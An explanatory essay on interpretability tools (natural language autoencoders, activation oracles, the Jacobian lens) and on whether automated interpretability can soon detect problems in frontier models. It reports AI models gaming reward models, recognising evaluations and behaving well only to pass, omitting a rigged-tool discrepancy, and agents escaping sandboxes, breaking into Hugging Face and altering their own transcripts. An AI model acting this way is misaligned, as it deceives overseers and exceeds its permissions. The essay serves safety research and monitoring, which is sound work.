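A natural language autoencoder (NLA) rebuilds activations as an SAE does, but from a few paragraphs of text instead of a few active features. Anthropic published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related one. Anthropic's NLA consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's vector in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that description and has to reproduce the original activation.

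If $h$ is the activation and $z$ is the description that the verbalizer (AV) writes, training minimises the average squared error of the reconstructor (AR):

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. In the open versions, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors.

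The formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. When the team trained directly from copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore use a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be tracking at the end of each one, and both halves of the NLA first train on these guesses. After this step they typically explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%.

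The most convincing result concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka and well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the NLA.

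The team also tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned of these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Auditing agents with an NLA sometimes discovered the cause of this behavior without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. According to a summary on Noqta (2026), the agents succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. The choice of layer also mattered, because explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models.

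Another use is to look for signs that a model has recognised a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate for ordinary coding could be as high as 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence that the model recognised the test. Noqta reports a larger difference, with flags on 26% of coding benchmark prompts but under 1% of real Claude.ai conversations.

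Making the test prompts more realistic never raised the rate of flags, which supports the method. But on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the NLA detected less awareness of being tested than the model's own written reasoning showed. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the relevant passage contained no sign of it. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises that it is being tested.

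Anthropic released the NLA training code, along with trained NLAs for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia hosts the Gemma 27B version, which reads layer 41, and the Llama version, which reads layer 53. According to Lin and Chanin, Neuronpedia's interface for researchers allows 120 requests an hour by default, each covering up to 16 tokens. At that rate, reading every token of a 10,000-token answer would take more than five hours.

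### Good reconstruction and false descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the model's input. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and putting more trust in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which were more likely to be true.

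These checks are possible because anyone can compare the description with the text. A claim about the model's plans or suspicions can't be checked against the text, so it would be useful if a low reconstruction error showed that the description was true.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that it does not. The researchers trained one NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B in the usual way. For a second NLA, they asked Claude to write false statements for the warm start. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of each NLA's claims were true of the text.

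| Warm start | Variance explained before reinforcement learning | After | Claims judged true before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best descriptions | 61% | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false descriptions | 33% | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up reconstructing activations almost equally well, though one was about ten times as accurate as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less accurate. One reason may be that reconstruction depends mostly on a few correct details. Claude usually quoted the end of the passage correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and an NLA trained only on the paragraphs about the last token still explained 67% of the variance.

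False statements may also carry information if they vary consistently with the text. If a verbalizer always describes exercise programmes as cookery books, the reconstructor can learn that "cookery book" stands for an exercise programme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction. But these tests would miss a code like this one, because the paraphrased or translated description would still refer to a cookery book.

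Training removes text that carries no information. When the researchers had Claude end every description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the NLA dropped the sentence within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration. The Opus 4.6 NLA is much more accurate, but it explains only 61% of the variance, less than either of the small NLAs, so the reconstruction score is also a poor measure of accuracy across models.

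Intervening on the model is a better test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the poem about a carrot and a rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description at the end of the first line, then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two outputs as a direction to add to the model's activation. At a high enough steering strength, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead, but the steering succeeded only about half the time and some of the endings were garbled. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where researchers had already located the planning.

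### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers a question about an activation instead of writing an open-ended description. Like a verbalizer, it is a further-trained copy of the model under study. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained on about a million examples. Training the Qwen3-8B oracle took 10 hours on one H100, and training the Llama oracle took 90 hours on one H200, a newer Nvidia processor. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a more recent version for Qwen3.6-27B that reads activations from every layer at once.

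Oracles suit investigators who already know what they are looking for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers ask with the two words in both orders and average the results, because the oracle might favour whichever word comes last.

Other effects of wording are harder to cancel. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from their verbalizers and found that rephrasing a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked why a model had answered a query about bypassing electronic locks the way it did, one oracle gave a made-up, unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Questions also suggest possible answers. If someone asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, an oracle can answer "yes" without using the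 activation. An unprompted mention of Russian in an NLA's output is therefore stronger evidence, although these outputs can also contain fabrications.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test of released Qwen3 oracles on safety tasks in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. Another group reduced false answers by sampling several answers to each question and keeping an answer only when enough of them agreed. This should remove random errors, but not mistakes the oracle makes every time.

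An oracle can also miss a concept that an activation represents. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation represents and what an oracle can put into words, and examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A negative answer from an oracle is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, unless the same oracle detects that concept in examples where researchers know it is present.

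### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, doesn't use a second language model, so it can't make up a sentence. It produces a ranked list of tokens from the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by measuring how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer would change the final residual stream. They average this effect over many prompts and over the current and all later tokens:

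$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t,\;s \ge t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $p$ runs over the prompts, $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{L,s}$ is the final residual stream at token $s$, which is either the same token or a later one. The result is one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by the matrix and then apply the steps that the model normally uses to turn its final vector into token probabilities:

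$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The top tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model more likely to write, immediately or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from the activation's effects in any one context. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies the final steps directly, which works well only in later layers.

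In the best-known example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this representation, Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant". If the activation contained 5 units of the "spider" direction and none of the "ant" direction, the swap would give it 5 units of "ant" and none of "spider", and leave the rest unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6".

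On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8".

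The lens captures only a small part of each activation. About 25 of its directions combined never explain more than 10% of the variance, but this part seems to matter more than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues located the intermediate concepts by another method, then split each one into the part the lens captures and the remainder. Swapping the captured part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

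### Fitting the lens to open models

Fitting the lens takes little compute because it requires no training. Each prompt needs one backward pass for every dimension of the residual stream. With a stream of 5,120 numbers, Anthropic's default of 1,000 prompts would take about 5 million passes over short texts, but Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts worked almost as well. For a 64-layer model with a stream of that size, the lens's matrices would contain about 1.7 billion numbers, compared with about 54 billion weights in the Qwen-Scope SAEs for a model of the same shape.

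Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda and two collaborators. They fitted a lens to the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 prompts. They also fitted one to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters, using four prompts, which took about an hour on eight H200s. The second lens seemed to work reasonably well, though they did not check it closely. The compute needed for fitting should therefore not prevent anyone with access to a frontier model from using the method.

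Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the results were mixed. The lens recovered intermediate concepts in translation and in text with typing errors, but the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Mistakes in the experiment or the weaker model may have caused those failures. On questions like the one about the spider, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and used closely related pairs like France and Paris. Even so, the replication doesn't confirm the most important evidence that the lens finds real intermediate steps.

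Other researchers can try it with the fitted lenses that Neuronpedia provides for 36 open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In Neuronpedia's demonstration of the spider question on a Qwen model, the top entry is "spiders".

### What the readers miss

The basic lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and the user has to connect them. Gurnee and colleagues have an extension for longer phrases but expect others can improve it. The lens also doesn't show how words relate to each other. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model is counting the legs of one spider or representing eight spiders.

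Chinese vocabulary offers a way around the first problem because a single token can represent a whole phrase. Nanda's team found that the Qwen lens often showed tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences. When they subtracted the directions for these tokens, the model more often missed puns and failed to continue a rhyme. They selected the prompts by hand and describe the findings as preliminary, but the example suggests that a lens with an English vocabulary may miss similar concepts.

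NLAs and oracles can use whole sentences, so they don't have this limit. They may still miss information that a model uses but can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The model might not be able to describe the trigger, even if other methods could detect it.

The lens also misses some routine processing. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the task required breaking lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the lens, though the model must have been tracking each line's length. The researchers warn that the lens might also miss harmful behaviour if training had made it routine.

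### What a model represents and how it computes it

All these methods are better at showing what a model represents than how the model computed it. Nanda calls this the difference between "variable" and "algorithm" interpretability. The lens can sometimes reveal a sequence of steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list at successively later layers. This suggests the order of the calculation, but it doesn't show which neurons did the multiplication or which attention heads brought in the 7.

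With NLAs, even an apparent step may be misleading, because the verbalizer is a language model that can make its own inferences. If an activation represents only "Dallas" and the verbalizer adds that Dallas is in Texas, a reader might wrongly conclude that the original model had identified the state.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used an attribution graph to check one of their explanations. Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491, and it reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The graph supported this. It traced the final answer to both numbers, but the stronger contribution came from features for numbers ending in 91 that were active before the call.

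| Method | Cost | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | An estimated 3,844 H100-hours to train a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B; one to two hours to annotate a graph by hand | Error nodes show what is missing; interventions can test each step | Steps leading to one token, usually without the reasons for attention |
| Natural language autoencoder | 576 H100-hours of reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B, plus the warm start; about 500 tokens of text per activation | Many specific claims are false, and the reconstruction score doesn't reveal which | Anything the verbalizer can put into words about one layer |
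| Activation oracle | 90 H200-hours for Llama 3.3 70B; one answer per question | Answers can be invented, vague or sensitive to wording | Only what someone thinks to ask |
| Jacobian lens | About 8 H200-hours for a 397-billion-parameter model, using four prompts; one matrix multiplication per layer to read | Swaps changed 54–70% of two-step answers in Claude models; mixed results on Qwen | Mostly single-token concepts after the first third of the layers |

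The models in the table differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gaps in compute are large. The lens needs little enough compute to run on every token of a long transcript, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. It therefore makes sense to scan with the lens, use an NLA on the passages that look unusual, and save attribution graphs and interventions for explanations that matter.

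Scanning with the lens alone would miss some problems. Nanda, reviewing tests in which Anthropic used auditing agents, notes that the lens did about as well as NLAs in some cases but much worse at explaining the switches between languages and detecting reward hacking. Agreement between the lens and an NLA is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both probably rely on how the model represents its vocabulary and could make the same mistake.

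## Whether automation can close the gap within a few years

AI agents can already label features, run interventions and describe activations in words, though not reliably. Forecasts of where this will lead differ widely, partly because people disagree about what it means to understand a model. A company could learn to catch most dangerous behaviour long before anyone can explain everything a frontier model computes.

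### What closing the gap could mean

The least demanding goal is to catch most of the serious problems in a frontier model, such as a tendency to deceive users or sabotage code. This doesn't require showing how the model produces the behaviour. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, discussed a goal of this kind on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025. The host, Wiblin, summarised it by saying that picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help, provided other techniques fill the gaps.

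Suppose a monitor covers 90% of concepts and detects a covered concept 90% of the times the model uses it. If the model uses a covered concept three times and the misses are independent, the monitor has a 99.9% chance of detecting it at least once. But it never detects the other 10% of concepts, so longer monitoring can't raise the overall detection rate above 90%. The rate for deception could be much lower if deceptive concepts are among the hardest to cover.

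A harder goal is an agent that can explain any chosen behaviour on demand, reporting what caused it and predicting which changes would have prevented it. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those graphs explained only single tokens.

The most ambitious goal is to account for nearly everything the model computes. One test would be to replace the model's activations with values predicted from the written explanations and see whether it performs as well. When OpenAI replaced the activations of one GPT-4 layer with its dictionary's reconstructions, the model performed only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. That test used the exact feature strengths, not strengths predicted from written explanations.

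Explaining one behaviour with certainty may be as hard as explaining the whole model. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI, points out that a perfect answer to one question requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. Explaining behaviours on demand is therefore a separate, easier goal only if users accept some risk of error.

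### Amodei's aim for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that the company aimed to reach the easiest of these goals, "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", by 2027. He also made a separate, longer-term forecast. He would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years (2030–2035), interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He compared this to an MRI scan that could reveal lying, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks.

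Amodei also thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, they might arrive years before the scan.

By early December 2026, the deadline was either a few weeks or about a year away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. Anthropic had made progress. It ran probes on every transcript during most of Claude Mythos 5's post-training, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) helped it trace unexpected switches of language to faulty training examples. But nobody has published a detection rate for serious problems that arose naturally, so there is no public evidence that the tools find most of them. The closest figure comes from a test in which auditing agents with an NLA, but without the training data, found the cause of a planted problem only 12–15% of the time. That task was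 harder than detecting the problem.

The investigation of a serious incident at OpenAI also shows that interpretability is far from routine use. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report on the incident and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic", which are also absent from OpenAI's 51-page report. The outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

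A word search is a crude test, and an incident at OpenAI doesn't measure what Anthropic can do. METR also couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Better interpretability tools would not have helped the investigators unless OpenAI had kept the model available or saved its activations. A simpler tool might have prevented the breach. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier.

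### DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team was disappointed by the progress of this work, including its own. It also found that most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviours it now cared about, which involve large models, long reasoning and agents acting in complex environments. The reconstruction error of dictionaries showed no sign of disappearing.

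The team now starts with a practical goal and chooses a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should track progress towards that goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning. They can still explore out of curiosity, but they aim to stop after two weeks and look for a task that would test whether they have learned anything useful.

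Part of the reason was the team's experience with SAEs in 2024. Researchers spent months improving reconstruction scores without learning whether the SAEs were useful, and learned much more once they tested the SAEs on practical tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) concludes that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected explanations but worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

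His favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misbehaviour in alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model often recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. Researchers compared activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction representing being tested, then subtracted it. The rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. The intervention might have caused some of the misbehaviour itself, and DeepMind's team calls this kind of side effect a core difficulty. Still, a very simple method made a flawed safety test more informative, and nobody had to explain the whole model to use it.

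Nanda doesn't expect interpretability to prove that a model isn't deceptive. In the 80,000 Hours interview, quoted in *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, he said he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model's complexity to give the robust guarantees some people want. He favours combining several methods, including probes. His argument is compatible with Amodei's aim, because interpretability could still catch many dishonest models without being able to certify that a model is honest.

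### Critics and defenders of the ambitious goal

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the field should have changed course much earlier. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he calls the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and criticises the field for deferring too much to prominent researchers. He left interpretability out of an earlier list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety because he doubted the mechanistic approach. The comment links to a longer article in which he calls the search for mechanistic interpretability misguided.

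Some sceptics argue that as systems grow more complex, faithful explanations of them must too, until they are useless. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up studying. That is a good reason to expect progress, but it is little guide to how soon, since biologists have studied cells for centuries and still can't fully explain one.

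Gao defends the ambitious goal by arguing that understanding the mechanism can separate explanations that look the same from the outside, such as whether a model is scheming or confused, and that this understanding is more likely to carry over to future models than a fix that works for unknown reasons. He points to a circuit published in 2022 that contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the feed-forward layers. His team's weight-sparse models perform tasks of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

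Those are small models built to be interpretable, so the comparison with an ordinary model isn't exact. Gao's next milestone is a fully interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018, and he accepts that methods like his may not scale to frontier models. He hopes that patterns found in small models will make larger ones easier to understand. A supportive commenter suggests calling a research programme promising if it could produce results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. Neither argument implies a complete account of a frontier model within a few years.

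Others worry about what the field loses by becoming more practical. A commenter on DeepMind's post argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so judging research by its expected impact discourages important discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that researchers who pursue both understanding and better scores end up prioritizing the scores. Defenders of the practical approach reply that most progress comes from modest improvements. DeepMind's team also points out that a proxy task can test understanding directly. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

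### Anthropic's change of strategy

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team's main long-term aim had been to break models down into interpretable components and describe how those components interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

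Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, developers will need monitors that read activations.

Demand for investigations has also grown because models have misbehaved in practice, attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Developers want to know what the model was "thinking" and why it acted, so they can fix the cause and explain it publicly. Lindsey also hopes interpretability will help predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

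Anthropic's reasons are mainly about urgency, whereas DeepMind's also included disappointment with the older approach, so Anthropic's decision is weaker evidence than DeepMind's that full decomposition can't work. It still makes a complete account less likely to come soon, because a team with unusually good access to frontier models is working on it less. Detection should benefit, although Lindsey expects results in 6 to 18 months, between June 2027 and June 2028, and part of that period falls after Amodei's deadline.

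### The case for fast automation

Automation can close the gap within a few years only if five things are true: frontier models contain usable units, extracting those units is affordable, agents can explain them, software can check most of the explanations, and all of this happens before the models change too much. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 33%. They are not independent, since better agents would help with most of them, but the calculation shows how confidence in each step can lead to overconfidence in the conclusion.

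### Usable units in the largest models

Cammarata is the most optimistic about using neurons as the units of analysis. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and he reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. If he is right, researchers can skip dictionary training and start with what he calls "rapid normal science," in which they would examine neurons and circuits directly and agents would run experiments on them at a scale no human team could match.

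There is much less evidence for the trillion-parameter models than for the smaller ones. Goodfire's more formal study tested a model with 35 billion parameters. inneratom-ai found that the number of neurons needed for each token rose with model size in all four model families it measured.

Detecting bad behaviour requires much less of the units than a full explanation does. Anthropic's monitoring of its Mythos models is good evidence that frontier models contain features and directions that can reveal some kinds of bad behaviour. No one yet knows whether any set of units can support a complete explanation.

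### The cost of a complete inventory

Amodei wrote in 2025 that even a small model might contain at least a billion concepts. If Claude 3 Sonnet has that many, the 30 million features Anthropic found in it would be at most 3% of them. The table estimates the cost for a billion features, using the earlier price estimates for labels and agents' experiments.

| Task for a billion features | Approximate cost |
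|---|---|
| One label each, at an assumed $0.001 | $1 million |
| InterpAgent with GPT-4o mini, at its measured price | $6 million |
| InterpAgent with GPT-5.4, at its estimated price | $124 million |
| An agent's experiments, at an assumed $1 | $1 billion |
| Training the dictionary for one layer | $200 million |

The training figure starts from the SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, which would take about 20 hours on one H100 if it had 112,000 features. A billion features is about 9,000 times as many. If the amount of training text grows as the number of features to the power of 0.65, as it did for GPT-4, it would be about 370 times as large:

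$$20 \times 9{,}000 \times 370 \approx 67 \text{ million H100-hours}$$

At $3 an hour, this comes to about $200 million. The estimate is very rough because it extends the trend to a dictionary 60 times as large as the largest one in the GPT-4 work. Skipping the decoder weights of inactive features would reduce the cost.

A large AI company could afford to train and label a complete dictionary of sparse features once, but probably not for every layer of every new model. Analysing neurons instead avoids the training cost, and monitoring only a few hundred dangerous concepts also avoids most of the labelling cost. Cost is therefore a serious obstacle to building a complete dictionary but not to detection, where the harder problem is knowing which concepts to look for.

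### How soon agents could do the research

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that auditing agents can already do useful parts of the work. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because different models learn similar representations. If so, a developer could use a model it already trusts to examine a new one. But similar representations don't guarantee that the weaker model can follow the stronger one's reasoning, and current agents still misread their own experiments.

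One forecast estimates when agents will be able to invent new interpretability methods, not just apply existing ones. It assumes this requires AI capable of tasks that take a person 40 to 1,000 hours, and that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 100 to 250 days. It gives a 66% chance that automation arrives between 2027 and 2030.

The result depends heavily on the required task length. According to *METR Time Horizons*, by early 2026 the length of tasks that models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. That is a doubling about every 110 days, near the fast end of the forecast's range. Even at that pace, going from 40-hour tasks to 1,000-hour tasks would take 1.4 years, and at the pre-2024 pace it would take 2.9 years.

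Time horizons may also exaggerate progress in interpretability. A program or an expert can check the results of METR's tasks, but an agent studying an unfamiliar model may not know whether its explanation is right. Automation by 2030 is plausible, but agents will probably automate the parts with clear tests first.

### Checking explanations without a person

The same forecast comes with a proposal for creating such tests. One agent develops an interpretability method using a set of training tasks. A second agent then uses the method on tasks that the first has never seen, and software compares its performance with what it achieves without the method. A simple version of the reward is

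$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[(p_t' - p_t) + \lambda\,(c_t - c_t')\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of new tasks. Without the method, the second agent scores $p_t$ on task $t$ using $c_t$ units of computation. With the method, it scores $p_t'$ using $c_t'$ units. The constant $\lambda$ sets the value of saving computation. If the method raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and cuts computation from 100 units to 40, with $\lambda = 0.001$, that task contributes 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16.

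Suitable tasks have answers that are easy to verify but take a lot of work to predict by experimenting with prompts. For example, the agent might predict how well a model will perform with the best possible prompt, or which of several examples would help it most if added to its training data. About 25 such tasks might be enough. The proposal rules out using another language model as the judge because the agent could learn to exploit the judge's biases.

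This could work well for predicting measurable behaviour. It would be less useful for finding a model that is pursuing a secret long-term goal, because nobody has a reliable set of correct answers and the goal might play out over a much longer period than any training task. Even if automated research succeeds on its tests, the forecast gives only a 5% chance that it first levels off at a full, readable account of the network. The forecast gives a 35% chance to a substantial but incomplete explanation, 25% to a collection of specialised tools that offer little general insight, 15% to methods that don't examine the model's internals at all, and 20% to other outcomes. These are one person's rough judgements, but they show that expecting rapid automation doesn't require expecting complete understanding.

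Gao is more hopeful about measurement. He proposes replacing activations with values predicted from written explanations and checking whether the model still works. He also proposes testing whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. But he wrote in December 2025 that every existing technique scored zero on the strongest tests, so researchers had to use weaker ones.

Goodfire has since made some progress on the first kind of test with its neuron descriptions, but it replaced only one neuron at a time. A complete account would require replacing many at once, and the errors from these replacements could accumulate.

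Interventions can also mislead, because when researchers remove one component, others may compensate, an effect called self-repair. Suppose a component adds 3 units to an answer's score, and after its removal other components add 2 more than before. The score falls by only 1, so an automatic test would underestimate the component's normal contribution by two-thirds. Freezing the other components would avoid this, but the experiment would no longer show how the rest of the model normally responds to the removal.

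DeepMind's team notes that a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Using detectors to improve a model also creates pressure to hide the signs they look for. Developers can avoid training a model directly against its detectors, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but choosing between models based on those detectors still creates some of that pressure.

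### When both sides speed up

AI is already speeding up the development of the models that researchers want to interpret. After an eleven-week assessment of Anthropic ending in October 2026, METR concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its central estimate was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

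The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier rate was underestimated, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

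Faster research doesn't help interpretability catch up if both sides speed up equally. Suppose that explaining a model to some standard would take $W$ years of work at the old pace, and that a new generation of models used to appear every $g$ years. If interpretability research now runs $s_i$ times as fast and model development $s_c$ times as fast, then the number of new generations that appear before the work is finished is

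$$\frac{W}{g} \times \frac{s_c}{s_i}$$

| Speed of interpretability | Speed of model development | Years to finish four years' work | New generations in that time, at one a year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The speeds for interpretability are invented, and treating faster improvement as more frequent generations is a simplification. But the first two rows show how someone can correctly predict rapid progress in interpretability and still be wrong that it will catch up, because catching up depends on the ratio between the two speeds.

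Either side could gain more from automation. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and much of interpretability still lacks good measures of success, so agents may speed it up less. But many interpretability experiments need little computing power, can run in parallel and don't require training a new frontier model. Companies can also influence the ratio by deciding how much computing power and agent time to give interpretability.

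Slowing development would also help. Amodei argued in 2025 that export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could spend part of it improving interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Finishing the work on the current generation would require holding back new models for 1.3 years at the invented speeds in the last row, or two years at those in the second row.

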